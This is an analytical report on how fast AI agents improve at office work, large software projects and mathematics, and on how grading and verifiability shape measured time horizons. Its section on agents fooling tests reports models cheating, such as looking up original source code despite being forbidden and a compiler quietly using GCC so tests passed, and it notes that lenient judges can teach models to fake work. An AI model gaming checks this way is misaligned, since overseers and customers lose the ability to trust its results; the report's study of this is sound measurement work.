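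Accepting bad work is the bigger danger for training. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a test of an AI agent as a judge of real freelance projects. The agent opened the AI's work and a professional's work in the proper applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers tuned the judge on four older AI systems until it accepted about as much of their work as human graders did, 3.3%. On two newer models, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 6.3% and 8.3%, respectively.

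So people had rejected about two-thirds or more of the GPT-5.5 projects that the judge accepted, even if the judge accepted every project that people accepted. The judge must also have accepted at least 12% of the projects that people rejected. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and supply a 3D model with realistic pictures. It made a good-looking picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude. A judge can catch this only by opening and inspecting the 3D file, which requires the computer skills that agents still lack.

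Suppose a developer trained on a judge like this, which passes every good attempt and 12% of the bad ones. If a model makes 50 attempts and four are good, the judge also passes five or six bad ones. More than half of the rewarded attempts are then bad. If the judge's mistakes are random, good attempts still score better on average and the model still learns, but it needs more practice. The number of attempts needed for an equally clear signal is roughly proportional to

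P(1 − P) / s²

Here P is the share of all attempts that the judge passes, and s is the difference between its pass rates for good and bad work. The numerator measures how much scores vary, and the denominator measures how strongly they depend on quality. A perfect judge has an s of 1, and the lenient judge has an s of 0.88. In the example, a perfect judge gives 0.08 × 0.92 / 1, or 0.074. The lenient judge gives 0.19 × 0.81 / 0.88², or 0.20, 2.7 times as much.

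| Share of attempts that are good | Share of rewarded attempts that are bad | Attempts needed, compared with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11% | 1.3 times |
| 8% | 58% | 2.7 times |
| 2% | 85% | 7.8 times |

The same judge does much more damage on hard tasks, where good attempts are rare. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted models to pass at least 2 to 3% of attempts at a task. At that pass rate, a judge that wrongly passes 12% rewards mostly bad work. A developer can reduce the damage by mixing in easier tasks, but the model then learns less about the hardest ones.

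In the report's earlier illustration, effort doubles every six months and the horizon doubles with it. Needing 2.7 times as many attempts would require 1.4 more doublings of effort. Random mistakes at a steady rate would therefore put the office-work horizon about nine months behind where it would otherwise be, without slowing its growth.

Grading mistakes that a model can learn to exploit are worse, because more practice makes them more common. If a judge keeps accepting faked pictures, training teaches the model to fake pictures. The Center for AI Safety's judge was about right for older models and badly wrong for newer ones, which suggests that such errors may grow as models improve. That would slow time horizon growth, as the verification explanation predicts. Barber and Denain's interviewees said their main worry was graders that models can cheat, and one founder said fixing them takes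 "many many iterations".

### What workers and experts accept

AI improved slowly at office work before most of this spending. In the survey by Mertens and colleagues, which ended in the third quarter of 2025, the share of AI answers that workers accepted rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year. Measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures), that was about a fifth of the rate for software.

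The 2.7-month doubling time found by Mertens and colleagues is a poor guide to speed for another reason. When they counted only answers better than an average worker's, the doubling time fell to 1.6 months, but the time for the failure rate to halve rose from 2.2–2.8 years to 3.2–4.5 years. Progress therefore looked faster by one measure and slower by the other, and they prefer the change in success rates. They also checked whether inaccurate estimates of task length had made success look less dependent on length than it is. Such errors could explain the difference from METR's results only if the typical estimate were wrong by a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausible.

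Computer and mathematical jobs did not stand out in this survey. Workers accepted 56% of answers in those jobs and 64% in office and administrative support, although the computer tasks took people an average of 20 hours, compared with three for the office tasks. Newer models improved by similar amounts in most kinds of jobs. But models could write only about 700 words and could not open files or run code, so the survey could not measure much of what a coding agent learns from practice.

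OpenAI's GDPval is closer to finished office work. Its tasks come from 44 occupations and include preparing tax returns, slides and short commercials. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience helped write them, and experts compare each AI result with a professional's. According to Kourabi and Patel, GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of these comparisons. A single score doesn't show how fast AI is improving. It also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. For example, GPT-5.2 succeeded on only 2.5% of the Center for AI Safety's freelance projects.

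Anthropic's Economic Index, a study of how people use Claude, also doesn't include the growth rate. The January 2026 report drew on a million conversations in Anthropic's app and a million API requests, all from November 2025. Claude rated whether each task had succeeded. The Decoder reports API success rates of about 60% on tasks that would take a person less than an hour and 45% on tasks of more than five hours.

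The two groups are at least 2.3 doublings of task length apart, and the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 between them, or at most about 0.26 per doubling. The slope on METR's software tasks is more than twice as steep. Users may also avoid giving Claude long tasks they expect it to fail, which would make the slope look flatter. The report is a useful check on Mertens and colleagues, since both found that task length affects success less in everyday work than in METR's suite.

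### Computer use, from two minutes to two hours

Agents have become good at short computer tasks. In early 2025 they succeeded on roughly half of OSWorld tasks, since METR's comparison put their horizon there at one to two and a half minutes and the median task takes people about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83.5% on a corrected version of OSWorld by June 2026. That is a rise of 1.6 in log-odds in about 14 months, or 0.1 a month, which is two-thirds of software's rate. The figure is rough because the benchmark changed and the starting point is an estimate. The true success rate may also be a few points higher, because Dong and colleagues found that 10 of 57 OSWorld failures were wrongly scored.

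Longer tasks remained hard. The median task in *OSWorld 2.0* takes a skilled person 1.6 hours, and the best agent, again Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. With partial credit, it earned 54.8% of the possible points. GPT-5.5 completed 13% and earned 49.5%, using about a sixth as many tokens. More computing mostly increased partial progress, and each extra percentage point of full completion took far more tokens than the first ones had.

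Success fell with task length, unlike in the worker survey. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of tasks that take people less than 45 minutes and under 10% of tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes. No model in that comparison completed any longer task. The 50% horizons of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were therefore below 45 minutes. METR has no software horizons for these two models, but GPT-5.4, released earlier, had a software horizon of 5.7 hours, more than seven times as long. *OSWorld 2.0* counts a task as completed only if the agent meets every checkpoint, so part of this gap reflects strict scoring.

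The agents failed because they forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and submitted work without checking it. Clicking in the wrong place seldom caused a failure. The agents spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes. A programmer's tests catch many such mistakes during the work, so tasks in fields without tests may be harder for agents to do, as well as harder to train them on.

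The 20.6% measures performance at one point in time, and later scores may not be comparable. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) tests agents on the same 108 tasks but gives them a command line as well as a mouse and keyboard. It also uses Qwen 3.7-Plus as agent, judge and simulated user, whereas the original used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge and simulated user for every agent. A higher score could come from a better model, better tools or a more lenient judge.

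### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, which supplied the projects for the automated-judge test, gives the best measure of growth on work that is hard to check. The Center for AI Safety runs it with the data company Scale AI. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the 240 projects come from 358 freelancers on the freelance site Upwork and range from logos and advertisements to floor plans and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and earned $200. Three trained graders compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. Their verdicts agree 94.4% of the time. The score is the share of projects that pass.

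When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of projects, about six. It typically failed because its work looked amateurish or lacked parts the client had asked for. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 passed 15.8%. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on a Dutch news site, reports that on 10 November Claude Fable 5.2 led with 41.3%, about 99 projects, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%.

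The article also reports the Center for AI Safety's claim that the score doubles every three months. This is consistent with the four doublings in about 12.5 months, but the starting score is uncertain. If the best agent had happened to pass three projects in 2025, the doubling time would be 2.5 months, and if it had passed ten, it would be 3.8 months. The pace must eventually slow because a score cannot exceed 100%.

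A doubling of the success rate is different from a doubling of the time horizon, which the Center for AI Safety could not calculate because models did about as well on long projects as on short ones, or slightly better. Models could not do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but they finished in minutes some digital art that takes people hours. The log-odds of success rose by 3.3 over the period, or about 0.26 a month, compared with 0.15 a month for METR's software tasks. At the software rate, a low success rate would double about every four and a half months.

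The projects stayed the same, but the agents' set-up improved. The 2025 agents had a budget of $30 a project. For GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety allowed $50 or $150, up to 24 hours, and a graphics processor where the project needed one. It also added a second agent to criticise each draft so that the first could improve it, and found that this helped. Some of the rise from 4.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 15.8% for Fable 5 therefore probably comes from the set-up. The later jump to 41.3% is based on one model.

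### Catching up with software

The table shows which results give a growth rate. METR's software figure is there for comparison.

| Measure | Who or what grades | Result | Growth in log-odds per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks | Automatic scoring | Horizon doubles about every four months | 0.15 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Experienced workers | 60% to 70% on 90-minute tasks, 2024 to 2025 | 0.03 |
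| OSWorld | Programs | Roughly 50% to 83.5%, 2025 to 2026 | About 0.1 |
| Remote Labor Index | Trained graders | 2.5% to 41.3%, October 2025 to November 2026 | About 0.26 |
| GDPval | Professionals | 71% won or tied by GPT-5.2 | Level only |
| Anthropic's Economic Index | Claude | 60% under one hour, 45% over five hours | Level only |
| *OSWorld 2.0* | Programs and a model | 20.6% completed in full, June 2026 | Level only |

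Growth is slowest in the earliest period and fastest in the latest. New investment would produce this pattern, but so would using different tests, since nobody has repeated the worker survey with models from 2026.

The index of freelance projects allows a rough estimate of how far AI progress on office work trails progress on software. On METR's fitted curve, a model that succeeds on 2.5% of 11.5-hour software tasks has a time horizon of about ten minutes. Projecting back from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes suggests that software horizons reached that length in spring 2024, about 19 months before the index launched. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, scored 21.3%, which corresponds to a horizon of about two and a half hours. Software horizons reached that length around June 2025, 15 months earlier. Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% corresponds to about seven and a half hours, which software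 horizons reached in January 2026, ten months earlier.

The lag therefore seems to have halved in a year. This estimate extrapolates METR's curve far into its tail and ignores the better equipment, but the trend looks more like catching up than a lasting lag. That counts against a strong version of the verification explanation, because the freelance projects are among the hardest work to check in any of these tests, and success on them has recently grown faster than on software.

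Growth on these projects does not mean that agents are ready to replace staff. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its general index.

The cause of the catch-up is hard to identify because office agents are increasingly coding agents. The Center for AI Safety runs the newer models it tests in Claude Code and Codex, with an added tool for clicking and typing. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort writing code, calling programming interfaces or editing files directly, compared with 37% for Claude Opus 4.7. A model that can write a script to fill in a spreadsheet benefits from programming practice even if it never trained on spreadsheets. Some of the growth in office performance may therefore come from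 developers' spending on coding.

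## Large software projects with and without a reliable test

Office agents do much of their work by writing code, so comparing office work with software cannot cleanly separate developers' focus on coding from verifiability. Comparing software projects that have thorough tests with projects that have none separates them better, because the same model, with the same training, can attempt both. If its horizon is much longer on the projects with tests, a general focus on coding cannot explain the difference. The two causes still overlap a little, because developers build practice tasks mostly from code that already has tests, and so train models most on the checkable part of programming.

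### A factor of twenty

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt expected horizons to double only every 170 days, but he revised his view in April 2026. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he considers software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check and that need few ideas beyond those already on the internet. He estimates that the 50% time horizon on these tasks is about 20 times as long as on METR's suite, where he had expected a factor of about 4, and he thinks a factor well above 100 is plausible. On tasks picked at random from the work inside AI companies, he thinks horizons are a half to a third as long as on METR's suite.

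METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Twenty times that is 240 hours, or six working weeks, and the figure for the company tasks would be four to six hours. Greenblatt also gives a wider range for the easily checked tasks, from a month to several years. A month of work is about 14 times METR's estimate, and three years of work is about 500 times.

These are one person's judgments, made without fitting a curve. He based them on new models beating his expectations twice in a row, on other people's demonstrations, including some that METR and Epoch AI had not yet published, and on his own trials. In those trials he gave agents two software projects that he thought would take one person 3 to 30 years, and he judged that the agents did 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. One result matched or beat a large commercial program in some respects and fell short in others.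 He expected the other to be mostly worse than the best free program of its kind. He did not name the projects, so nobody else can check the estimates.

He also gave the agents an AI research task where results were easy to check but the starting point was hard to improve, because people had already optimised it. The agents made between a few days and a little over a week of progress. They spent most of their time on small adjustments and were poor at finding good ideas or choosing between them. In his trials, then, the agents did months of work on easily checked tasks only when those tasks needed little invention.

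### Checking in training and checking on the job

Greenblatt thinks easy checking helps in two ways. Developers can train a model on a checkable task, as verifier's law predicts, and use the score to compare versions of the model. The agent can also use the check while it works. It writes tests, runs them, fixes whatever fails and repeats, so a bad early decision seldom ruins the project. This helps even if the model has had no extra training on that kind of project.

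He sorts tasks into three groups. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Task | Can the developer score attempts in training? | Can the agent check its own work? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and cheap to check | Yes | Yes | Rewriting a program while the original is there to compare with |
| Checkable only in training | Yes | Not easily | A contest maths problem whose answer key the model never sees |
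| Hard to check | Not easily | Not easily | Deciding which features a new product needs |

Greenblatt thinks performance drops much more from the top row to the middle row than from the middle row to the bottom one. If so, checking on the job matters more than checking in training. That would support verifiability as a reason for long software horizons, but weaken the usual explanation, which is that verifiability helps through RL. It would also mean that most of the advantage would remain if developers stopped favouring code.

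METR can score all of its tasks, but an agent often cannot check its answers step by step. Greenblatt attributes most of the factor of 20 to such differences between tasks. He thinks better scaffolds would help on METR's suite but not close most of the gap.

Some simple arithmetic shows how checking on the job could produce such a factor. Suppose an agent makes a mistake that would ruin its project once every k hours of work on average. As with the driving software, its 50% horizon is then 0.69k. If the agent finds and repairs a share c of these mistakes, only the rest can ruin the project:

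horizon = 0.69k / (1 − c)

With k at 17.4 hours, the horizon without any repairs is 12 hours.

| Share of mistakes the agent repairs | Horizon | Compared with no repairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 hours | 1 |
| 75% | 48 hours | 4 times |
| 95% | 240 hours | 20 times |
| 99% | 1,200 hours | 100 times |

In this model, Greenblatt's forecasting error amounts to assuming that one in four fatal mistakes slips through when it was really one in twenty. If the tests cannot detect 2% of fatal mistakes, persistence can make the horizon at most 50 times as long. The model leaves out that, in real projects, repairs take time and can introduce new mistakes.

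### What agents have built

The best-documented of these projects is a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions a processor can run. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described it in February 2026 in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on one code base, each in an endless loop that started a new session whenever the last one ended. No agent was in charge. Each claimed a task by writing a small file with its name, merged the finished work with the others' changes and then deleted the file.

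Epoch AI and METR measured similar work more systematically. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, an agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It can run the original any number of times, read the documentation and score its version against visible tests. On average the benchmark hides 34% of the tests, so an agent cannot pass by copying the expected outputs into its program. A task counts as solved only if every output matches exactly. One of the 25 programs is gotree, a toolkit for biologists who work with evolutionary trees.

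| Project | Size | Time and cost | What people supplied | Remaining defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler, by Claude Opus 4.6 | 100,000 lines of code | Two weeks, just under $20,000 | Test suites, scripts, automatic checks on every change, and an existing compiler to compare with | Slow output, a buggy assembler and linker, and dependence on the existing compiler for one part of starting Linux |
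| gotree, by Claude Opus 4.7 | About 16,000 lines in the original, with more than 40 commands | 14 hours, $251 | The original program, its documentation and visible tests | One failed test out of 2,001 |
| Greenblatt's two projects | 3 to 12 months of human work, by his estimate | Not published | One to two hours of written guidance, then occasional reminders | Bugs, missing features and low code quality |

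Epoch AI estimates that gotree would take an engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks. That is 7 to 57 times METR's 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, in line with Greenblatt's factor. But gotree is a single success that Epoch AI chose as an example. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56% at the benchmark's launch and that every model failed on the most complex programs. The agent that ran for 19 days cost $2,600 on one task.

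The compiler can build Linux for three kinds of processor, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites. It needed a lot of human preparation. Carlini spent most of his effort on tests and feedback, and warned that the verifier has to be nearly perfect, or Claude will solve the wrong problem. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added a system that rejected changes that broke existing features. He tried hard to fix several of the remaining defects but could not.

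Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, passes on a review of the compiler by Chris Lattner, who created the Swift language and the LLVM compiler tools and was generally impressed. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* cited a much harsher comparison, saying that the agents had built only the easier parts and copied the hard ones, and that the compiler was more than 100,000 times slower than a real one. Carlini himself says that the code the agents' compiler produces with every optimisation switched on is less efficient than the code the standard compiler GCC produces with none. Tests of whether a compiled program gives the right answer do not measure its speed.

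Remembering code from training may also help agents. Carlini's agents had no internet access, but C compilers are among the most widely published programs, and the model's training data probably included several. Epoch AI screened its programs for signs that models remembered the code. Agents rebuilt some programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did, so Epoch AI thinks memory was not the main cause but cannot rule out that it contributed.

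The results were very different when the tests were hidden. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) also had agents rebuild programs that they could run but not read. It used 200 programs, with a median of 8,635 lines. None of the nine models completely rebuilt any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on only 3% of the programs.

The benchmarks differed in spending as well as in whether the tests were hidden. Claude Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 on a program here, compared with $251 on gotree. It submitted its work after an average of 93 steps, so the limits that Yang and colleagues set, 1,000 steps and six hours, do not explain the low spending. Greenblatt noticed that his own agents also tended to treat their work as finished before they had tried anything difficult. A visible list of failing tests may help mainly by showing an agent that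 it has more to do. Running both benchmarks with the same budget, programs and instructions would show how much the tests contribute, but nobody has done this.

### Code that passes and code that people accept

A test suite checks only part of what makes code usable. Usable code also needs to be documented, readable, consistent with the surrounding project and covered by tests for whoever changes it next. In 2025, METR gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and checked both whether its code passed the tests and whether it was usable. The projects' maintainers had needed an average of 1.3 hours per task.

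The agent's code passed the maintainers' own tests, which it never saw, in 38% of runs. That fits the one-hour horizon METR had measured for the model on its usual suite. METR then read 15 of the attempts and found that none could be merged into the project as they stood. Four of the 15 had passed the maintainers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of the four had poor documentation, and three had formatting problems. METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to repair each of the four, a third of the time the original work had taken.

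The earlier study had a tiny sample, and METR's staff judged the work instead of the projects' maintainers. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) fixed both problems. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, along with 47 human-written fixes that their projects had accepted years before. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each fix. They accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

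After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below their test score. Reviewers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style, but others broke something else or did not solve the reported problem.

METR does not claim that the models were incapable of better work. Each had one attempt with no feedback, whereas a human programmer revises a change after review. METR expects that better instructions would solve many of the problems. The result therefore applies to one way of using the models, which is also how automatic benchmarks and most RL environments use them.

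AI developers also differed in how much they improved code quality. GPT-5's changes were much weaker in code quality than those of Anthropic's models, and most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality. Because tests measure code quality poorly, the difference between the companies probably comes from their training choices. Here, developers' emphasis seems to matter more than how easily the work can be checked.

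Newer models still do much worse under stricter standards. Snorkel AI (2026), a data company, tests agents on senior-level programming tasks and publishes a "tasteful solve rate". In July, three models tied for first at about 35%. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* later listed Claude Opus 5.5 first at 39.3%. Snorkel AI also lists results for 36 longer problems that track how code quality decays as a program grows, where the leading agents have a core solve rate of about 70% but a strict solve rate of about 15%.

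### When an agent can fool the test

If an agent can get a good score without doing the work, the task is harder to check than it looks. Counting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as success instead of failure raised its METR horizon from 11.3 hours to more than 270, which is more than four and a half doublings. At four months per doubling, that difference equals a year and a half of apparent progress.

Agents sometimes cheat by looking up existing solutions. Yang and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with internet access and told the models that cheating was forbidden. Nine AI judges read each record, and a majority found cheating on 20 to 36% of tasks for the three stronger models, usually because the model had looked up the original source code. The judges disagreed on 40 to 57% of those models' tasks, so the amount of cheating is uncertain. In METR's study of 18 tasks, several agents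 found the human solution on GitHub, and METR discarded those runs. Snorkel AI removed five tasks from its score after it caught agents copying fixes from newer releases of the same software.

Epoch AI tried to prevent such methods. It copies the agent's code to a separate computer that doesn't have the original program, and compares outputs there. It then told agents to cheat if they could, and none succeeded. The rebuilding results are therefore more trustworthy than most scores for long tasks.

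In large projects without such protection, someone has to notice the cheating. Claude's compiler could not produce code small enough for the 16-bit phase in which Linux starts on some processors, so it used GCC for that phase. The tests passed because Linux started. Carlini called this cheating and reported it, but a customer who saw only the test results might not have known. Such cheating could also grow with task length, since a longer project gives an agent more chances to take a shortcut. Measured horizons would then grow faster than real ability, especially in fields where the verifier is the only check.

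### A crowd of newcomers

One commenter on Greenblatt's post offered a different reading of the long horizons. The commenter proposed defining a project's horizon as the smallest T at which an unlimited supply of people could finish it if each person worked on it for only T hours and then left.

Rebuilding a program from its tests suits a crowd like that. A newcomer who knows almost nothing about the project can pick one failing test, run the original program to see what should happen, fix the code and check that the other tests still pass. The commenter thought that a few days or a week per person might be enough for the projects Greenblatt described, although one person working alone might need months or years. The crowd would make many mistakes that the tests did not cover and leave code that is hard to maintain, and the agents fail in roughly the same way. The commenter thought the agents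 succeeded at the very long projects mainly because the work is easy to split, and less because developers can run RL on such tasks.

Greenblatt broadly agreed, and thought it reasonably likely that the horizon on this definition was a few days. A horizon of 24 to 40 hours would be two to three times METR's 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which would remove most of the factor of 20. He noted that his estimate did not assume unlimited labour, since he was comparing agents that cost 1 to 100% as much to run as people would cost. He suggested giving each person a week and limiting the total labour to about 100 times the normal amount. He also expected AI agents to become unusually good at working this way, because they read a colleague's notes quickly.

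When the compiler project had hundreds of separate failing tests, each of the 16 agents took a different one and the work went quickly. Then the agents tried to compile Linux, which is a single large job. They all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so 16 agents were no better than one.

Carlini solved this by compiling most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If Linux then failed, Claude's compiler had mishandled at least one of its files, and giving it fewer files narrowed down which. Each agent could now look for a different bug in different files. The project became easy to split once a test could locate the faulty part, so splitting and verifiability were not independent causes here. The method required a finished compiler to compare with, and a team building something new would have no equivalent.

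Much ordinary software is harder to divide. Greenblatt's examples are systems in which many computers work at once and programs that depend on clever algorithms, both of which are hard to build through small repairs. A new product is also hard to build this way when its owner does not yet know what it should do. On such work the crowd would need a longer T, and an agent would probably lose most of its advantage.

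### Does the gap widen?

These comparisons show large differences in how long the time horizons are, not in how fast they grow. In the arithmetic above, an agent that always repairs 95% of its mistakes has, at every date, a horizon 20 times as long as it would otherwise have, so its horizon grows at the same rate. Greenblatt corrected his estimate from 4 to 20, which does not show that the real factor grew fivefold.

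Horizons grow faster if agents get better at catching mistakes. Suppose horizons would double three times a year without this improvement, and the share of mistakes that slip through halves every year. That adds a fourth doubling each year, which shortens the doubling time from four months to three. Greenblatt also thinks that each doubling will become easier than the last, because an agent that always notices and repairs its errors could work on a project of any length. He believes easily checked software has already reached this stage, and has forecast horizons of years to decades for it by the end of 2026.

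*Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% on the rebuilding benchmark and that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. If both scores cover the same tasks, the log-odds of success rose by roughly 1.1 in a year, or 0.09 a month, compared with about 0.15 a month on METR's software tasks. The time horizon could still be growing quickly if success on these projects falls only slowly as they get longer. If the log-odds fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, as is usual on METR's tasks, the horizon would double 1.8 times a year. At half that slope, it would double 3.6 times a year, or once every three to four months.

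Carlini's account suggests a sudden change more strongly. He had tried the same project with earlier models, and the first Claude Opus 4 versions could barely produce a working compiler. Claude Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large program. Claude Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, produced one that compiled Linux. He gives no scores for the earlier attempts, and his set-up may have improved along with the models. If splitting is the main reason for success, we would expect a jump.

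The evidence that AI time horizons grow more slowly on hard-to-check software is weaker than the evidence that they are shorter there. Kwa and colleagues found a similar pace of improvement on messier and cleaner tasks, but this does not settle the question because all of those tasks were scored automatically. Greenblatt thought the gap between METR's suite and work inside AI companies was not growing rapidly. OpenAI's 46% success rate on research tasks of two to four hours suggests a gap of at least five times by October 2026. That is wider than Greenblatt's figure of two or three times, but research tasks are not a random sample of company work.

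In the maintainers' study, the acceptance rate rose by 9.6 percentage points a year less than the test score (standard error 5.5). METR calls this weak evidence. When it kept only the models that were the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). In one of the three projects, acceptance rose faster than the test score. Acceptance would also rise by fewer points if maintainers always refused the same share of the changes that pass. If they refused half, a rise in the test score from 40% to 80% would raise the acceptance rate from 20% to 40%, even though passing code had become neither better nor worse.

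Greenblatt does expect judgment to improve more slowly than other skills. By judgment he means making sensible choices when the right answer isn't obvious, such as how to structure a program or which problem to fix first. He thinks it comes mainly from pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, or from RL in the same field, and that it carries over poorly between fields. He guesses that pretraining progress is two to three times slower than AI progress overall. If horizons on work limited by judgment grew that much more slowly than a trend of doubling every four months, they would double every 8 to 12 months, and the gap between that work and other software work would grow about three- or fourfold each year. A gap growing that fast should soon be visible in studies like the maintainers', whose newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

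## Mathematics: progress in a second easily checked field

A program can check much of mathematics as easily as it can run a test suite, but few customers pay for theorems. If software horizons grow fast because developers favour coding, mathematics should progress more slowly, but if the reason is that code is easy to check, mathematics should keep up. Mathematics has kept up, and on some measures it has progressed faster than software. However, developers did not neglect mathematics, so this is not a fair test of the two explanations.

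### Answer keys, proof checkers and referees

Problems with a single answer are the easiest to check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) is the research-level part of its mathematics benchmark. A model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often a whole number, and a program marks it right or wrong. But the answer key can be wrong. In June 2026 Epoch AI fixed errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. A model trained on a key like the old one would sometimes lose points for correct answers.

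A program can check a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, even though a proof has no final answer to compare with a key. Lean's kernel, a small core program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses Lean to test AI on 68 problems, all open in August 2026, that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Its checker compiles the model's proof in isolation and confirms that it proves exactly the required statement. It then confirms that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and runs the whole proof through the kernel again. A model therefore cannot pass by proving a similar theorem, by redefining a term so that the statement becomes trivial, or by leaving a placeholder for a hard step.

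Mathematicians usually write proofs in prose, and experts have to read them. The First Proof project, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe, tests AI on problems that its contributors had solved but never published, and experts read the proofs. In its second round, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems. Two or three of the thirty referees read each of the 39 submissions, and they gave at least one passing grade on seven of the ten problems. The referees also judged novelty, clarity and citations, and could ask for revisions instead of rejecting a flawed proof.

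That round needed about 100 referee reports. Training a model on 1,000 such problems, with 50 attempts at each and two referees per attempt, would require 100,000.

### From 6% to 98% on Tier 4

In July 2025, the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was 6.3%, and most leading models scored zero (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). GPT-5.2 Pro later raised the record from 19% to 31% (Epoch AI, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 raised it to 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In April 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported 39.6% for GPT-5.5 Pro. Five months later, OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra (*GPT-6 Astra*).

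The problems changed in June 2026, so the table lists scores for the original and corrected sets separately. It leaves out the two public sample problems, which Epoch AI does not count. The Decoder reported the GPT-5.5 figure for the corrected set.

| Model | Released | Original set (48 problems) | Corrected set (41 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 6.3% | |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 31% | |
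| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 38% | |
| GPT-5.5 (Pro version on the original set) | April 2026 | 39.6% | About 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | | 87.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | | 97.6% |

GPT-5.5's score almost doubled from the old set to the corrected one, and the corrections alone could account for that. Its 39.6% on the old set is 19 problems out of 48. If it solved the same 19 again and all 12 corrected problems, it would have 31 out of 41, or 76%. The old set may also have had a ceiling of about 60%, if no model could score on a flawed problem. Much of the apparent jump in scores in the summer of 2026 therefore came from repairs to the benchmark.

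Progress was still fast within each set. On the original problems, the log-odds of success rose by about 2.3 in the year between o4-mini and GPT-5.5 Pro, or 0.19 a month, compared with 0.15 for METR's software tasks. On the corrected problems, they rose by 0.4 to 0.6 a month between April and September. That range is wide because a single problem changes the log-odds a lot with scores so close to 100%. The testing conditions also became more generous. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that the token limit rose tenfold in November 2025, and Epoch AI ran some of the Pro models by hand on ChatGPT's website.

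These figures can't be converted into a doubling time without knowing how long each problem takes a person and how steeply success falls as problems get longer. Epoch AI says only that a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. If every problem took exactly one week, a rise from 6% to 98% would show that a model's time horizon had passed one week, but not whether it had started at an hour or three days. A benchmark also stops measuring growth once models solve nearly all of it.

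Two studies converted mathematics scores into time horizons. METR found a doubling time of about three months on practice versions of a school contest in 2025, and Holmes and Schmitt found one of 75 days on Project Euler problems up to March 2026. Both are shorter than the four months typical of software.

### Problems that nobody had solved

GPT-6 Astra did far worse on open problems. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each of the 68 Erdős problems, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of Astra solved two, at a cost of $218 and $247. The other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

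They then made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, bringing the total cost, including the first run, to more than $220,000. Astra solved three more problems, two of them in only one attempt out of three. It completed 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems and solved none.

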